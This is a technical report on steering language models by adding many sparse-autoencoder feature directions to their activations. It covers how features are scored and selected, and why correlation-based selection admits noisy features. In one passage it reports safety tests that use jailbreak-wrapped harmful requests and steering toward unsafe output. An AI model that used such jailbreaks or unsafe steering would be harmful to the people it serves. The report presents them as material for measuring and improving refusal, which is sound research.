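# Mass steering of language models with sparse autoencoder features: how selecting features by correlation goes wrong

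## Sparse autoencoder features and mass steering

Mass steering changes a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. An operator adds many directions at once to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large learned set. Some features correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a language or a literary style. The operator usually picks the dozens or hundreds of features whose activity correlates best with the wanted behaviour.

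### The residual stream and its features

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) points out that all communication from earlier layers to later ones passes through the residual stream. A single layer contributes only a small fraction of the total, so an error in one layer's output does limited damage, while an error in the residual stream significantly harms the model's predictions. A deliberate edit to the residual stream also affects everything downstream, which makes it a powerful but risky place to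 intervene.

Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because the same position often responds to unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is superposition. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises this hypothesis, in which a model represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another. Similarly, a sheet of paper can hold any number of arrows pointing in different directions, though only two can be perpendicular to each other. A reader can still work out which features are active as long as only a few are active at a time.

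An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer vector z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from z:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constant vectors b_enc and b_dec. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Two common choices are JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the K largest entries. The number zᵢ, called the activation of feature i, measures how strongly the feature is present. The vector dᵢ, a column of W_dec, is the feature's decoder direction, and the feature contributes zᵢdᵢ to the model's activation. Lieberum and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length one, so zᵢ alone determines the size of that contribution.

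Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second counts the nonzero entries of z, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for using one fewer feature. Without the second part, a set of features larger than the activation could copy it exactly, and the features would mean no more than the activation's individual numbers. The pressure to use few features pushes each one towards a recognisable meaning. But the loss doesn't measure meaning or tie a feature to one concept, so Lieberum and colleagues call the SAE's entries "latents" and keep the word "feature" for the concepts the model itself may represent. Most of the steering literature uses "feature" for both.

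If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, an SAE with one feature per dimension cannot list them all, so SAE builders use many times more features than dimensions. The Gemma Scope release includes a residual-stream SAE with 131,072 features, usually written 131K, for every layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers. That is more than 30 times the length of the activation, and about 5.5 million features over the whole model. Only a small number fire on any given token. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models that are 16 to 64 times as wide as the activation and keep only 50 or 100 features per token.

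The people who train an SAE choose its width. Lieberum and colleagues also offer a 16K version for every layer of Gemma-2-9B and a version with about a million features for three of the layers, all trained on the same kind of activation. They note that many of the more than 30 million features in their release likely overlap. So a list of features is one possible way to divide up the activation, and an operator who steers with it can only choose among the features that division provides.

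### Steering with one feature

To steer with a single feature, the operator adds its decoder direction to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the decoder direction and α is the steering strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The model then continues its computation with h′ in place of the original vector.

The Qwen Team gives two examples of the simplest case, in which one feature matches the wanted change. In the first, a Qwen3 model received an English prompt and switched to Chinese partway through its reply. The team ranked the features by how strongly they fired on the faulty reply, found a Chinese-language feature near the top, and suppressed it; the reply then stayed in English. In the second, the model had to continue a story in modern Chinese, and activating a classical Chinese feature shifted the continuation to a classical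 literary style. Each is a single illustration, and the team gives no success rates.

The equation adds to the original activation h, not to the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. Another option is to change the entries of z and use the decoder's output as the new activation. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* because the model loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and this reduced accuracy to nearly zero in their experiments.

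Steering with a single feature also changes the activation along other features' directions. For a second feature with decoder direction d₂, the activation's component along d₂ goes from h·d₂ to h·d₂ + α(d·d₂). Unless d and d₂ are perpendicular, the change grows with α. Superposition makes overlap between directions unavoidable, since there are more feature directions than dimensions.

### The running example: a knowledge conflict

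A language model answering a question with the help of a passage can draw on parametric knowledge, which training stored in its weights, and contextual knowledge, which the passage supplies. A knowledge conflict arises when the two disagree. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) give the example of asking a model whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the country declares war on Germany on April 6, 1917. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again, the model still answered "Germany".

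Steering in this example aims to make the model follow the passage and answer "Taiwan". Because that answer is historically false, it is unlikely to have come from the model's memory, so we can tell from it which source the model used. In practice, the passage is more often a document that is newer or more specialised than the model's training data, and users expect the answer to reflect it. They do not always want this, since a retrieved document may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore steer in both directions, towards the passage and towards memory.

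Researchers test this kind of steering mainly on two datasets.

NQ-Swap applies the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. A program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another entity. Longpre and colleagues graded a sample in which the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, and judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, against 98% of the originals.

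Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) created Macnoise, short for "machine-generated noise", in *Why So Gullible?* They objected that swapping only the entity often leaves contradictions, as when a passage gives a company a new founder but keeps the old founder's wife and her surname. They found such mismatches in 27.5% of the entity swaps they inspected. For Macnoise, they had a stronger language model revise each passage so that it no longer supported the original answer but still answered the question and stayed roughly the same length. They found no such mismatches in the sample they checked. Their aim was the opposite of the steering researchers', since they wanted models to resist false passages.

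An example in either dataset has four parts: the original passage, its answer, the altered passage and the altered answer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the examples in which the unsteered model gives the original answer despite the altered passage, and counts a success when steering produces the altered answer. Its unsteered scores are therefore close to zero. Zhao and colleagues also include the examples in which the model already follows the passage, so their unsteered scores are much higher, and the two sets of percentages cannot be compared directly.

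### From one feature to hundreds

Mass steering extends the single-feature equation to a weighted sum. At each edited layer ℓ, with a selected set of features S_ℓ, the edit is:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + Σ αᵢdᵢ, summed over the features i in S_ℓ

Each feature has its own weight. A feature associated with the unwanted behaviour can have a negative weight, so that the same edit promotes one behaviour and suppresses the other. Methods differ in how they set the weights and which score they use to choose the features in S_ℓ. When the operator edits several layers, the edits compound, so the activation at layer 30 already reflects everything added at layers 23, 24, 25 and 29.

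Those layer numbers come from SpARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, which is the standard example of mass steering on knowledge conflicts. On Gemma-2-9B, it edits six layers (23 to 25 and 29 to 31) using 401 features, with 55 to 107 per layer. Of these features, 238 are associated with following the passage and 163 with following memory. They make up only about one in two thousand of the features available in those layers, and Zhao and colleagues describe the set as small. It is very large, however, compared with the single Chinese-language feature in the Qwen example. Zhang and colleagues, who call this practice mass steering, say good results require more than 50 features in a single layer. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested batches of 100 to 1,500 features in one layer.

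The method does change the behaviour it targets. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B gave the passage's answer to 46% of the questions without steering and to 74% when SpARE steered it towards the passage. Steering towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 26% to 44%. The doubts about mass steering concern how many of the selected features contribute to these changes, and how the others affect the model.

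### Why anyone would edit so many

The main reason to steer many features at once is that a behaviour may have no feature of its own. An SAE trained on a lot of text can easily devote a feature to a property of text, such as being written in Chinese. A way of handling information, such as trusting the passage over memory, may instead show up as a pattern across many features, none of which means exactly that. Zhao and colleagues built SpARE on the hypothesis that a combination of SAE features, rather than any single one, represents the choice between passage and memory. SAEs also tend to divide one concept among several similar features (feature splitting), which is another reason to expect a behaviour to involve more than one.

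Some evidence from outside question answering is consistent with this. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) takes one steering vector for each of five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and tool use, and breaks each vector down into SAE features. None of the five vectors was close to a single feature. It took between 48 features (autonomy) and 113 (tool use), out of 16,384, to account for half of a vector's squared length, and between 228 and 462 to account for 90 per cent. The effect on behaviour may be divided quite differently, however, because a feature can make up a sizeable part of the vector and still contribute nothing to what the agent does.

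### Correlation and effect

The central problem of mass steering is that a feature's statistics can be a poor guide to its effect. To choose a batch, the operator records which features are active when the model behaves as wanted and which are active when it does not, then keeps the features that best separate the two cases. Liu and colleagues state the assumption behind this step, that a feature with a higher score will steer more strongly. Recording activations does not test this assumption. A feature may be active whenever the model follows the passage because it helps cause that behaviour, or because an earlier feature causes both. In the second case, adding the feature's direction changes the activation but not the answer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that single features that looked relevant to a concept, judging by the text that activated them, were often poor at steering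 towards it. The output score, a separate measure of a feature's influence on the output, identified effective features much better. The paper steered with one feature at a time and left open how several features combine or interfere, which is a further difficulty when steering with a batch of 400.

Such a batch can contain both noisy and redundant features. Editing a noisy feature disturbs the model without changing the behaviour. A redundant feature may change the behaviour, but it adds little to the effect of the other selected features. Steering with each feature alone identifies the noisy ones, since they have no effect on the behaviour by themselves. It cannot identify redundant ones, because two features may each work well alone and work no better together. Detecting redundancy requires removing a feature from the batch and checking whether the result changes.

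The literature does not consistently distinguish "redundant" features from "noisy" ones. Zhang and colleagues mostly use "redundant" for features whose own steering effects are weak, which this report calls noisy. They also use it in the stricter sense, for a feature that an edit in an earlier layer has already activated, so that adding it again gives no further benefit.

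## How features are scored, selected and added

Published mass steering methods follow the same sequence of steps but carry out nearly every step differently. The operator collects examples with and without the wanted behaviour, runs the model on them and records the SAE activations. The operator then scores every feature, keeps the highest-ranked ones, sets a coefficient for each, and adds the weighted sum of their decoder directions to the residual stream while the model answers.

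### Collecting examples and recording activations

For SpARE, Zhao and colleagues give the model questions with altered passages and sort the cases by whether it answers from the passage or from memory. Each prompt opens with three sample questions and answers that show the format. Passage and memory agree in these samples, so the samples do not bias the model toward either source. Zhao and colleagues record the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its answer from it.

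He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, label examples by the prompt instead. They wanted a model to follow an instruction, such as translating a sentence into French, without including the instruction in the prompt. They built 800 pairs of prompts from sentences in fifteen languages, with the instruction in only one prompt of each pair. They worded each instruction six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese. A vector built from a single wording captured the meaning of that particular sentence and barely worked for a paraphrase.

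The third method, STA (Steering Target Atoms), comes from *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which calls SAE features "atoms". The paper's main aim was to stop models from producing harmful text. STA pairs each question with a safe answer and an unsafe answer, runs the model on both versions, and averages each feature's activation over the answer tokens. The model writes neither answer, so the two groups differ in the text it reads, not in its own behavior.

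In *CorrSteer* (ICML 2026), Cho, Wu and Koshiyama argue that activations on the prompt mostly reflect how the model processes its input, while steering is supposed to change its output. They let the model write its own answer, mark it right or wrong, and record activations only on the generated tokens. When they adapted SpARE and two other methods to use generated tokens, all three improved.

A feature has an activation on every token of an answer, so scoring the feature requires combining these into one value. Cho and colleagues use the highest activation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, steering with features chosen this way raised the refusal rate from 45% to 68%, while steering with features chosen by average activation lowered it to zero. Averaging makes a feature look weak if it fires on only two or three tokens of a long answer.

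### Five ways to score a feature

The simplest score is the difference in mean activation between the two groups:

Δaᵢ = mean of zᵢ with the behaviour − mean of zᵢ without it

Scoring features by the difference in their mean activation between examples with and without the behaviour favours features with large activations. Suppose one feature fires at strength 5 on 80 of 100 examples with the behaviour and 20 of 100 without it, and another fires at strength 50 on 60 and 40. The first scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the second scores 30 − 20 = 10, although the first separates the groups far better.

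Counting how often a feature fires removes this dependence on scale. In SAIF, the score of feature i is the share of pairs in which the instruction switches it on:

Cᵢ = (pairs in which feature i fires with the instruction and not without it) / N

A feature that fires on every prompt correctly scores zero. But pairs in which the instruction turns the feature off do not lower the score, so a feature that turns on and off for unrelated reasons can still get a fairly high score. STA uses the net difference in firing frequency, Δfᵢ = fᵢ(with) − fᵢ(without), so pairs in which the feature turns on and pairs in which it turns off cancel out.

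STA also applies the mean difference, and a feature must pass both tests:

keep feature i if Δaᵢ ≥ α and Δfᵢ ≥ β

Here α and β are thresholds, and this α is unrelated to steering strength. Requiring both conditions is meant to exclude features that are strong but not selective, or selective but weak.

SpARE uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about which answer the model gave:

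I(Zᵢ; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [ P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y)) ], summed over activation values z and answers y

If the feature and the answer are unrelated, P(z, y) equals P(z)P(y) everywhere, so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero. With base-2 logarithms and two equally common answers, a feature can score at most 1 bit.

This example scores features only on whether they fire. For the feature that fires on 80 of 100 examples of one kind and 20 of 100 of the other, 40% of the 200 examples are "fires, first kind" and 40% are "silent, second kind", while the two mismatched combinations have 10% each. If firing were unrelated to the kind of example, each combination would have 25%. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.54 − 0.26 ≈ 0.28 bits. For the feature that fires on 60 and 40, the same calculation gives 0.6 × log₂(0.3/0.25) + 0.4 × log₂(0.2/0.25)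 ≈ 0.03 bits. The first feature has three times the gap in firing frequency and nearly ten times the mutual information.

Mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't show which of two groups a feature fires on more. With groups of equal size, a feature that fires on 20% of the first and 80% of the second scores 0.28 bits, the same as one with the rates reversed. SpARE therefore needs a second step, which assigns each feature to the group where its mean activation is higher.

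CorrSteer uses the Pearson correlation between a feature's activation and a correctness mark y:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) Var(y))

This score can be positive or negative, and Cho and colleagues keep only features with a positive score. It measures how well a straight line relates activation to success, which in their view suits an SAE because its decoder combines features linearly. The formula needs only six running totals, which the researcher can update batch by batch without storing the activations, as SpARE must. Running the whole procedure on 4,000 questions, including the evaluation, took Cho and colleagues about nine minutes on one graphics card.

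The table shows four of these scores for three imaginary features, again based only on whether each feature fires. SAIF's score depends on how the firings fall within the pairs, so the table gives a range for it.

| Fires on (with / without, of 100 each) | Net frequency difference | SAIF score | Mutual information | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.28 bits | 0.60 |
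| 60 / 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.03 bits | 0.20 |
| 10 / 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 bits | 0.23 |

All four scores rank the first feature highest, but they order the other two differently. Frequency scores rank the feature that fires often, and slightly more in one group, above the rare feature that never fires in the wrong group. Mutual information and correlation reverse that order. A real SAE layer with 131,072 features has few strong ones, so most of a large batch consists of features whose rank depends on the score used.

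The real calculations also differ from the table because Zhao and colleagues estimate mutual information from the activation values themselves. A feature that fires on every example can therefore still score well if it fires more strongly in one group. The same is true of correlation and the mean difference, but both frequency scores give such a feature zero.

It is less clear how much the choice of score matters in practice. Cho and colleagues compared their correlation score with SpARE's mutual information on Gemma-2-2B, using generated tokens for both. They conclude that correlation is better, but the gaps are mostly within the noise. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, steering with the best-correlated feature of each layer gave 55.5% and mutual information gave 55.0%, against 52.2% without steering. On HarmBench, the refusal rate was 74% with correlation and 65% with mutual information,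 but each varied by 9 to 14 points between runs. On ambiguous questions that test for social stereotypes, mutual information scored 64.8% and correlation 62.1%, though a pruned version of the correlation batch reached 66.0%. Using some informative score matters a great deal, since features picked at random reduced MMLU accuracy to about 6%.

### Cutting the list

A ranking does not fix the size of the batch. SAIF takes a fixed number, the 15 highest-scoring features in one layer. STA puts both of its thresholds at the top-35% mark for its main experiments and at the top-4% mark for a test on personality. SpARE uses a cumulative share. Zhao and colleagues sort the features of a layer by mutual information, I₁ ≥ I₂ ≥ … ≥ I_M, and take the smallest k for which

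(I₁ + I₂ + … + I_k) / (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_M) ≥ K

The operator chooses K, a proportion between 0 and 1. The batch is the smallest set of top features that together account for that share of the layer's total mutual information.

Suppose the scores in a layer add up to 500 bits and K is 0.01, so the scores in the batch must add up to at least 5 bits. Suppose ten features score 0.28 bits each, followed by a long tail of features at about 0.03 bits each. The top ten supply 2.8 bits, and reaching 5 bits takes 74 more features from the tail. The batch then has 84 features, a size typical of SpARE's layers on Gemma-2-9B, and 88% of them are 60/40 features. The 500-bit total includes every feature in the layer, so a faint apparent signal spread over tens of thousands of irrelevant features raises the total, and the rule then admits more features.

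Suppose a feature with a large effect on the answer scores 0.03 and ranks 120th. To include it, the operator has to raise K until the batch collects 6.1 bits, which also adds the 35 features ranked between the old cutoff and the useful one. Because K applies to every edited layer, raising it to reach one feature enlarges the batches in all of them. Zhang and colleagues found this situation in layer 30 of Gemma-2-9B, where weak features rank near the top and the most useful one ranks relatively low. They give this as one reason mass steering ends up with so many features.

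Zhao and colleagues set K by trial on held-out questions. With the steering strength fixed at 1, they tried values of K from 0.1 down to 0.01, chose one, and then tried strengths from 1 to 3. They chose K = 0.07 for Llama-3-8B, 0.06 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.01 for Gemma-2-9B, whose SAEs are much sparser. Because 0.01 is the lowest value in the range they describe, a smaller value might have worked as well. They judged each setting by how often it changed an answer taken from the passage into a remembered one or the reverse, so any damage to the model's other behavior would not have lowered a setting's score.

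### Setting the coefficients and making the edit

All four methods base the steering strength on the features' normal activations. In CorrSteer, a feature's coefficient is its mean activation over the correctly answered examples. In SAIF it is μᵢ + βsᵢ, the mean activation plus an adjustable multiple of the standard deviation, and β is zero by default, which leaves only the mean. In STA it is Δaᵢ, the mean difference also used as the feature's score. SpARE starts from the mean activation in the relevant group, weighted by the model's confidence in each answer, which Zhao and colleagues found slightly better than a plain mean.

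STA turns its coefficients into one fixed vector:

v = Σ Δaᵢdᵢ + b_dec, summed over the selected features

h′ = h + λv

The strength λ is normally 1, and the operator adds the same v for every question. The second term, b_dec, is the decoder's constant vector, which is part of any reconstruction of an activation. It does not depend on which features are selected, so STA adds the same b_dec whatever behaviour the operator is steering towards.

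Cho and colleagues found that adding this constant in a single layer raised MMLU accuracy on Gemma-2-2B from 52% to 55%, apparently because it lengthened the residual stream vector and made the model follow the required answer format. The same kind of edit lowered accuracy on the ambiguous stereotype questions from 59% to 54%. When they added the constant in several layers, the additions accumulated and disturbed the model's normalisation of its activations, so they left it out of CorrSteer's multi-layer steering. STA avoids this accumulation because it edits only one layer, but its results may still be partly due to b_dec.

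SpARE's edit depends on the input. To steer the model towards the passage, the operator removes features associated with memory and adds features associated with the passage, and the current activation caps both:

removed amount = min(zᵢ, m̄ᵢ) for each memory feature

added amount = max(c̄ᵢ − zᵢ, 0) for each passage feature

h′ = h + α(Σ added amountᵢ · dᵢ − Σ removed amountᵢ · dᵢ)

Here m̄ᵢ is the feature's mean activation when the model answers from memory, and c̄ᵢ is its mean activation when the model follows the passage. Steering towards memory swaps their roles. The formula subtracts one decoded vector from another, so the constant b_dec cancels out.

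Suppose a passage feature usually has a value of 6 when the model follows the passage. If its value is now 2, the edit adds 4, and if it is already 9, the edit adds nothing. If a memory feature usually has a value of 5 and is now at 3, the edit subtracts 3, and if it is inactive, the edit subtracts nothing. The caps therefore leave a feature unchanged when it is already at a level the operator wants.

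The steering strength α then multiplies each change. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhao and colleagues use α = 3 to steer towards the passage and 1.8 to steer towards memory. At α = 3, the passage feature in the example rises by 12, from 2 to 14, more than twice its usual level. The memory feature falls from 3 to −6, which the SAE could never assign because its activations cannot be negative. In effect, the caps determine which features the edit changes and in what proportion, but no longer limit how far it pushes them.

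Another method is to change the entries of z and decode the result into a new activation. This nearly destroyed accuracy when Zhao and colleagues tried it, but He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, used it to raise Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 94% to 100%. Their selection rule looks stricter than any of the scores above, because they keep only features that fire on prompts of one kind and never on the other. It would exclude the 80/20 feature but keep one that fired on a single positive prompt in a hundred and on no negative prompts.

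The methods also differ in where they apply the edit. SpARE and SAIF change only the last token of the prompt. CorrSteer changes that token and every token the model generates afterwards, so it applies the same edit hundreds of times in a long answer. SAIF edits the model's final layer. On French translation, moving its edit one layer earlier cut the share of at least partly successful outputs from 64% to 33%, and edits in earlier layers mostly produced repetitive text. SpARE works best in the middle layers, where Zhao and colleagues could also detect a knowledge conflict most reliably from the activations.

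### Removal and addition in SpARE

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of SpARE's edit separately on NQ-Swap and found that only the complete edit worked. Removing only the features of the unwanted behaviour reduced the model's score to zero for both passage answers and remembered answers. Adding only the features of the wanted behaviour gave worse results than no steering. Dropping the caps and using fixed amounts regardless of the input gave results close to those of the unsteered model.

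Zhao and colleagues interpret the zero as proof that removal takes away the original behaviour. That is possible, but a model whose output has broken down would also score zero on both counts, and an exact-answer metric does not distinguish the two cases. The poor result for addition alone is more informative. They selected the passage features because these accompany the wanted behaviour, yet boosting them alone did not make that behaviour more common. These features contribute, if at all, only once the edit has weakened the competing ones.

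CorrSteer shows the opposite pattern, improving several benchmarks by only adding features. When Cho and colleagues instead subtracted features that correlate with wrong answers, one in each layer, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 14% to below 1%. They point out that many of these features are inactive when the model is about to answer correctly, so subtracting them only distorts the activation. SpARE's cap prevents this because it subtracts nothing when a feature is inactive. The cap probably explains part of the disagreement, although the tasks and models also differ.

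### What the methods achieved

SpARE has the strongest results of the four on the running example. Zhao and colleagues compared it with six alternatives (counting two versions of one method), among them methods that add a dense vector to the activations and methods that adjust the output probabilities. They also compared it with in-context learning, which places a few sample questions in the prompt whose answers follow the passage (or, for the other direction, memory). Every method answered the same questions with the same five sets of sample prompts, and an answer counted only if it matched the target exactly. For Llama-3-8B the percentages were:

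| Dataset and direction | Unsteered | SpARE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, towards the passage | 42.7 | 77.7 | 73.4 (in-context learning) |
| NQ-Swap, towards memory | 26.6 | 47.5 | 43.7 (in-context learning) |
| Macnoise, towards the passage | 69.4 | 92.2 | 88.5 (a dense vector) |
| Macnoise, towards memory | 19.0 | 30.7 | 29.5 (in-context learning) |

SpARE came first in all four rows, and also in the corresponding rows for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Its margin was large on Macnoise with Gemma-2-9B, where the model followed the passage 88.0% of the time, against 59.3% without steering and 64.1% with the next best method. Elsewhere the margin was often a few points, and in the last row of the table it is smaller than the variation between sample prompts. SpARE's consistency is better evidence for it than the size of its margins. No other method did well in every setting.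 In-context learning, which came closest to SpARE on NQ-Swap, did worse than no steering when used to steer Llama-3-8B towards the passage on Macnoise.

Some evidence also suggests that the edit reproduces the model's natural way of following a passage. When an unsteered model follows the passage, a few values in its residual stream become much larger than the others from about layer 19. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern from layer 19 on after steering Llama-3-8B towards the passage at layer 15, and steering towards memory reduced it. They do not explain why this happens.

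SAIF provides the clearest support for using several features at once. A language model judged whether each output fully carried out the instruction (strict success) or at least responded to it (loose success). Steering Gemma-2-2b-it towards French translation with the top 15 features achieved 23% strict and 64% loose success, so it worked less well than putting the instruction in the prompt, which scored 75%. He and colleagues also varied the number of features from 1 to 30. The top feature alone never produced a translation, and neither did a feature that visibly responds to words about translation. Steering with fewer than five features almost never worked. Success rose clearly at around ten features, peaked at 15 and fell steadily towards 30.

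Two of the 15 features at that peak seemed unrelated to French or translation. One is associated with tokens such as "Here" and "Below", the other with fragments of program code. Either they help in a way that their tokens do not reveal, or the batch works in spite of them. He and colleagues did not determine which, and adding features in rank order cannot show it, because every batch beyond a certain size contains both features.

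STA's main test concerned harmful output. Wang and colleagues used SafeEdit, a set of unsafe requests that arrive wrapped in 48 kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of often innocent-looking openings that tend to lead models into toxic text. They averaged the share of safe responses over the two:

| Model | Unsteered | Best prompt | Dense vector | STA |
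|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 60.0 | 63.2 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 83.9 | 88.6 | 95.1 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 61.1 | 70.7 | 72.2 |

The dense vector in the third column is the difference between the model's mean activations on safe and unsafe answers, computed without an SAE. Wang and colleagues scaled it to the same length as STA's vector. Prompts that told the model to be responsible helped much less than either kind of steering. The instruction-tuned Gemma model already responded safely to 97% of the RealToxicityPrompts, so nearly all of its gain came from the jailbreaks, where safe responses rose from 70% to 96%. Steering also somewhat worsened performance on arithmetic problems.

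A steered model can score as safe because its output has broken down. When Wang and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned model hard in the unsafe direction, with λ below −8, its safety score rose to 100% because it had begun to repeat harmless tokens instead of writing sentences. The results in the table do not have this problem, because they come from λ = 1, where fluency was almost the same as without steering.

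The same experiments give an estimate of how much feature selection contributes. On the base Gemma model, STA gained 23.5 points over no steering. The dense vector, which involves no feature selection, gained 19.9, and a version that uses the SAE without either of STA's two thresholds gained 21.0. Dropping only the frequency condition lowered the gain by 2.3 points, and dropping only the amplitude condition did not lower it. On a test of whether models prefer immediate to delayed rewards, all three kinds of steering performed about equally well.

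## Noise in the scores: small samples and confounded labels

When an operator compares tens of thousands of features with a few hundred labelled examples, some features will match the labels by luck and can rank near the top. A feature can also rank highly because the label is confounded, meaning that the examples with the behaviour also differ from the others in some other way, such as topic or answer format, and the feature responds to that difference. Adding more examples reduces the effect of chance but does not fix a confounded label.

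### How large a chance correlation can be

Consider a feature with no connection to the behaviour. Over unlimited examples, its correlation with the label would be zero. Over n examples, it typically lands within about 1/√n of zero, which is 0.10 for 108 examples. A score of 0.10 would impress nobody, but the operator scores all M features of a layer and keeps the highest. The largest of M independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the mean, so the best of M unrelated features scores about

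r_max ≈ √(2 ln M / n)

For an SAE with M = 16,384 features, √(2 ln M) is 4.4. The highest correlation an unrelated feature reaches by chance is about 0.42 with 108 examples and about 0.07 with 4,000. The number of examples affects this correlation much more than the size of the SAE does. Eight times as many features raise 0.42 only to 0.47, while four times as many examples halve the correlation.

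Mass steering selects a whole batch of features, which makes chance more of a problem. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived how well the best combination of several predictors fits an outcome unrelated to all of them. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) warns that even a correlation of 0.92 between an outcome and such a fit may not be noteworthy when there were very many predictors to choose from. So if a batch of 400 features separates two small groups of examples almost perfectly, that is weak evidence that the batch has anything to do with the behaviour.

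The formula is approximate because SAE features are neither normally distributed nor independent. Features that split one concept have correlated activations, so a layer contains fewer than M independent draws. Many features also never fire on the recorded tokens, so they cannot correlate with anything. Both facts make the true figure lower than the estimate.

Unbalanced labels can make chance correlations higher. Suppose only 11 of 108 examples show the behaviour, and a feature fires on just two examples. If both are among the 11, its correlation is 0.41. About ten in a thousand such features would reach 0.41 by luck. A more extreme case probably occurred in CorrSteer, where Cho and colleagues used 108 HarmBench prompts to select features for refusing harmful requests. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.71% of the test prompts. If the selection sample was similar, it contained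 about one refusal, and any feature that fired on that answer alone had a correlation of 1. Steering still raised the refusal rate to 18%, so at least some of the selected features were useful.

A large difference in mean activation is partly due to chance when the sample is small. STA uses this difference as both a feature's score and its coefficient, so a feature that scores well by luck also gets too large a coefficient. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in dense steering vectors. As the number of contrastive examples grew, the raw difference between the two groups' activations shrank, but steering improved.

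### Sample size and spread in CorrSteer

Cho and colleagues repeated their experiments with several random seeds, using different examples for feature selection each time. The table compares three of their benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B, including GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The chance figures come from the formula above. The next column gives the correlations of the features CorrSteer selected, one in each of 25 layers.

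| Benchmark | Examples | Chance correlation (rough) | Selected features | Steered score and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.12 to 0.40 | 55.5 ± 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.35 | 40.3 ± 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 108 | 0.42 | 0.69 to 0.78 | 73.8 ± 8.8 |

On MMLU, even the weakest selected feature is clearly above the chance level, and the result barely changes from run to run. On GSM8K, several selected features are close to the chance level. Their automatic descriptions include crime scene investigations, performance venues and semiconductor manufacturing, which have no obvious connection to solving word problems. The average steered score is 14 points below the unsteered one, and with a spread of 24 points, at least one run must have scored very low. Cho and colleagues attribute this more to the task than to the sample size, since solving a problem in several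 steps may need different steering at each step. Sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because HarmBench has a ninth as many examples and a much smaller spread.

Part of the 8.8-point variation on HarmBench comes from the test prompts, because each seed also draws a new set. The unsteered model's score varied by 2.8 points for this reason, so most of the 8.8 points must come from differences in which features CorrSteer selected and how strongly it added them. Cho and colleagues conclude that 100 examples are the minimum and that stable results need 4,000.

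A small validation set can add noise too. In the pruned version of CorrSteer, Cho and colleagues steer with each selected feature alone and keep it only if accuracy rises on separate validation examples. For HarmBench, they reserve 3% of the data, or 12 prompts, so one prompt changes the score by 8 points. Pruning on HarmBench lowered the average refusal rate from 74% to 66% and more than doubled the spread, to 20 points. On GSM8K, where the validation set had 50 problems, pruning prevented the bad runs and brought accuracy back to 53%, about a point below the unsteered model.

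### Repairing a vector built from 50 pairs

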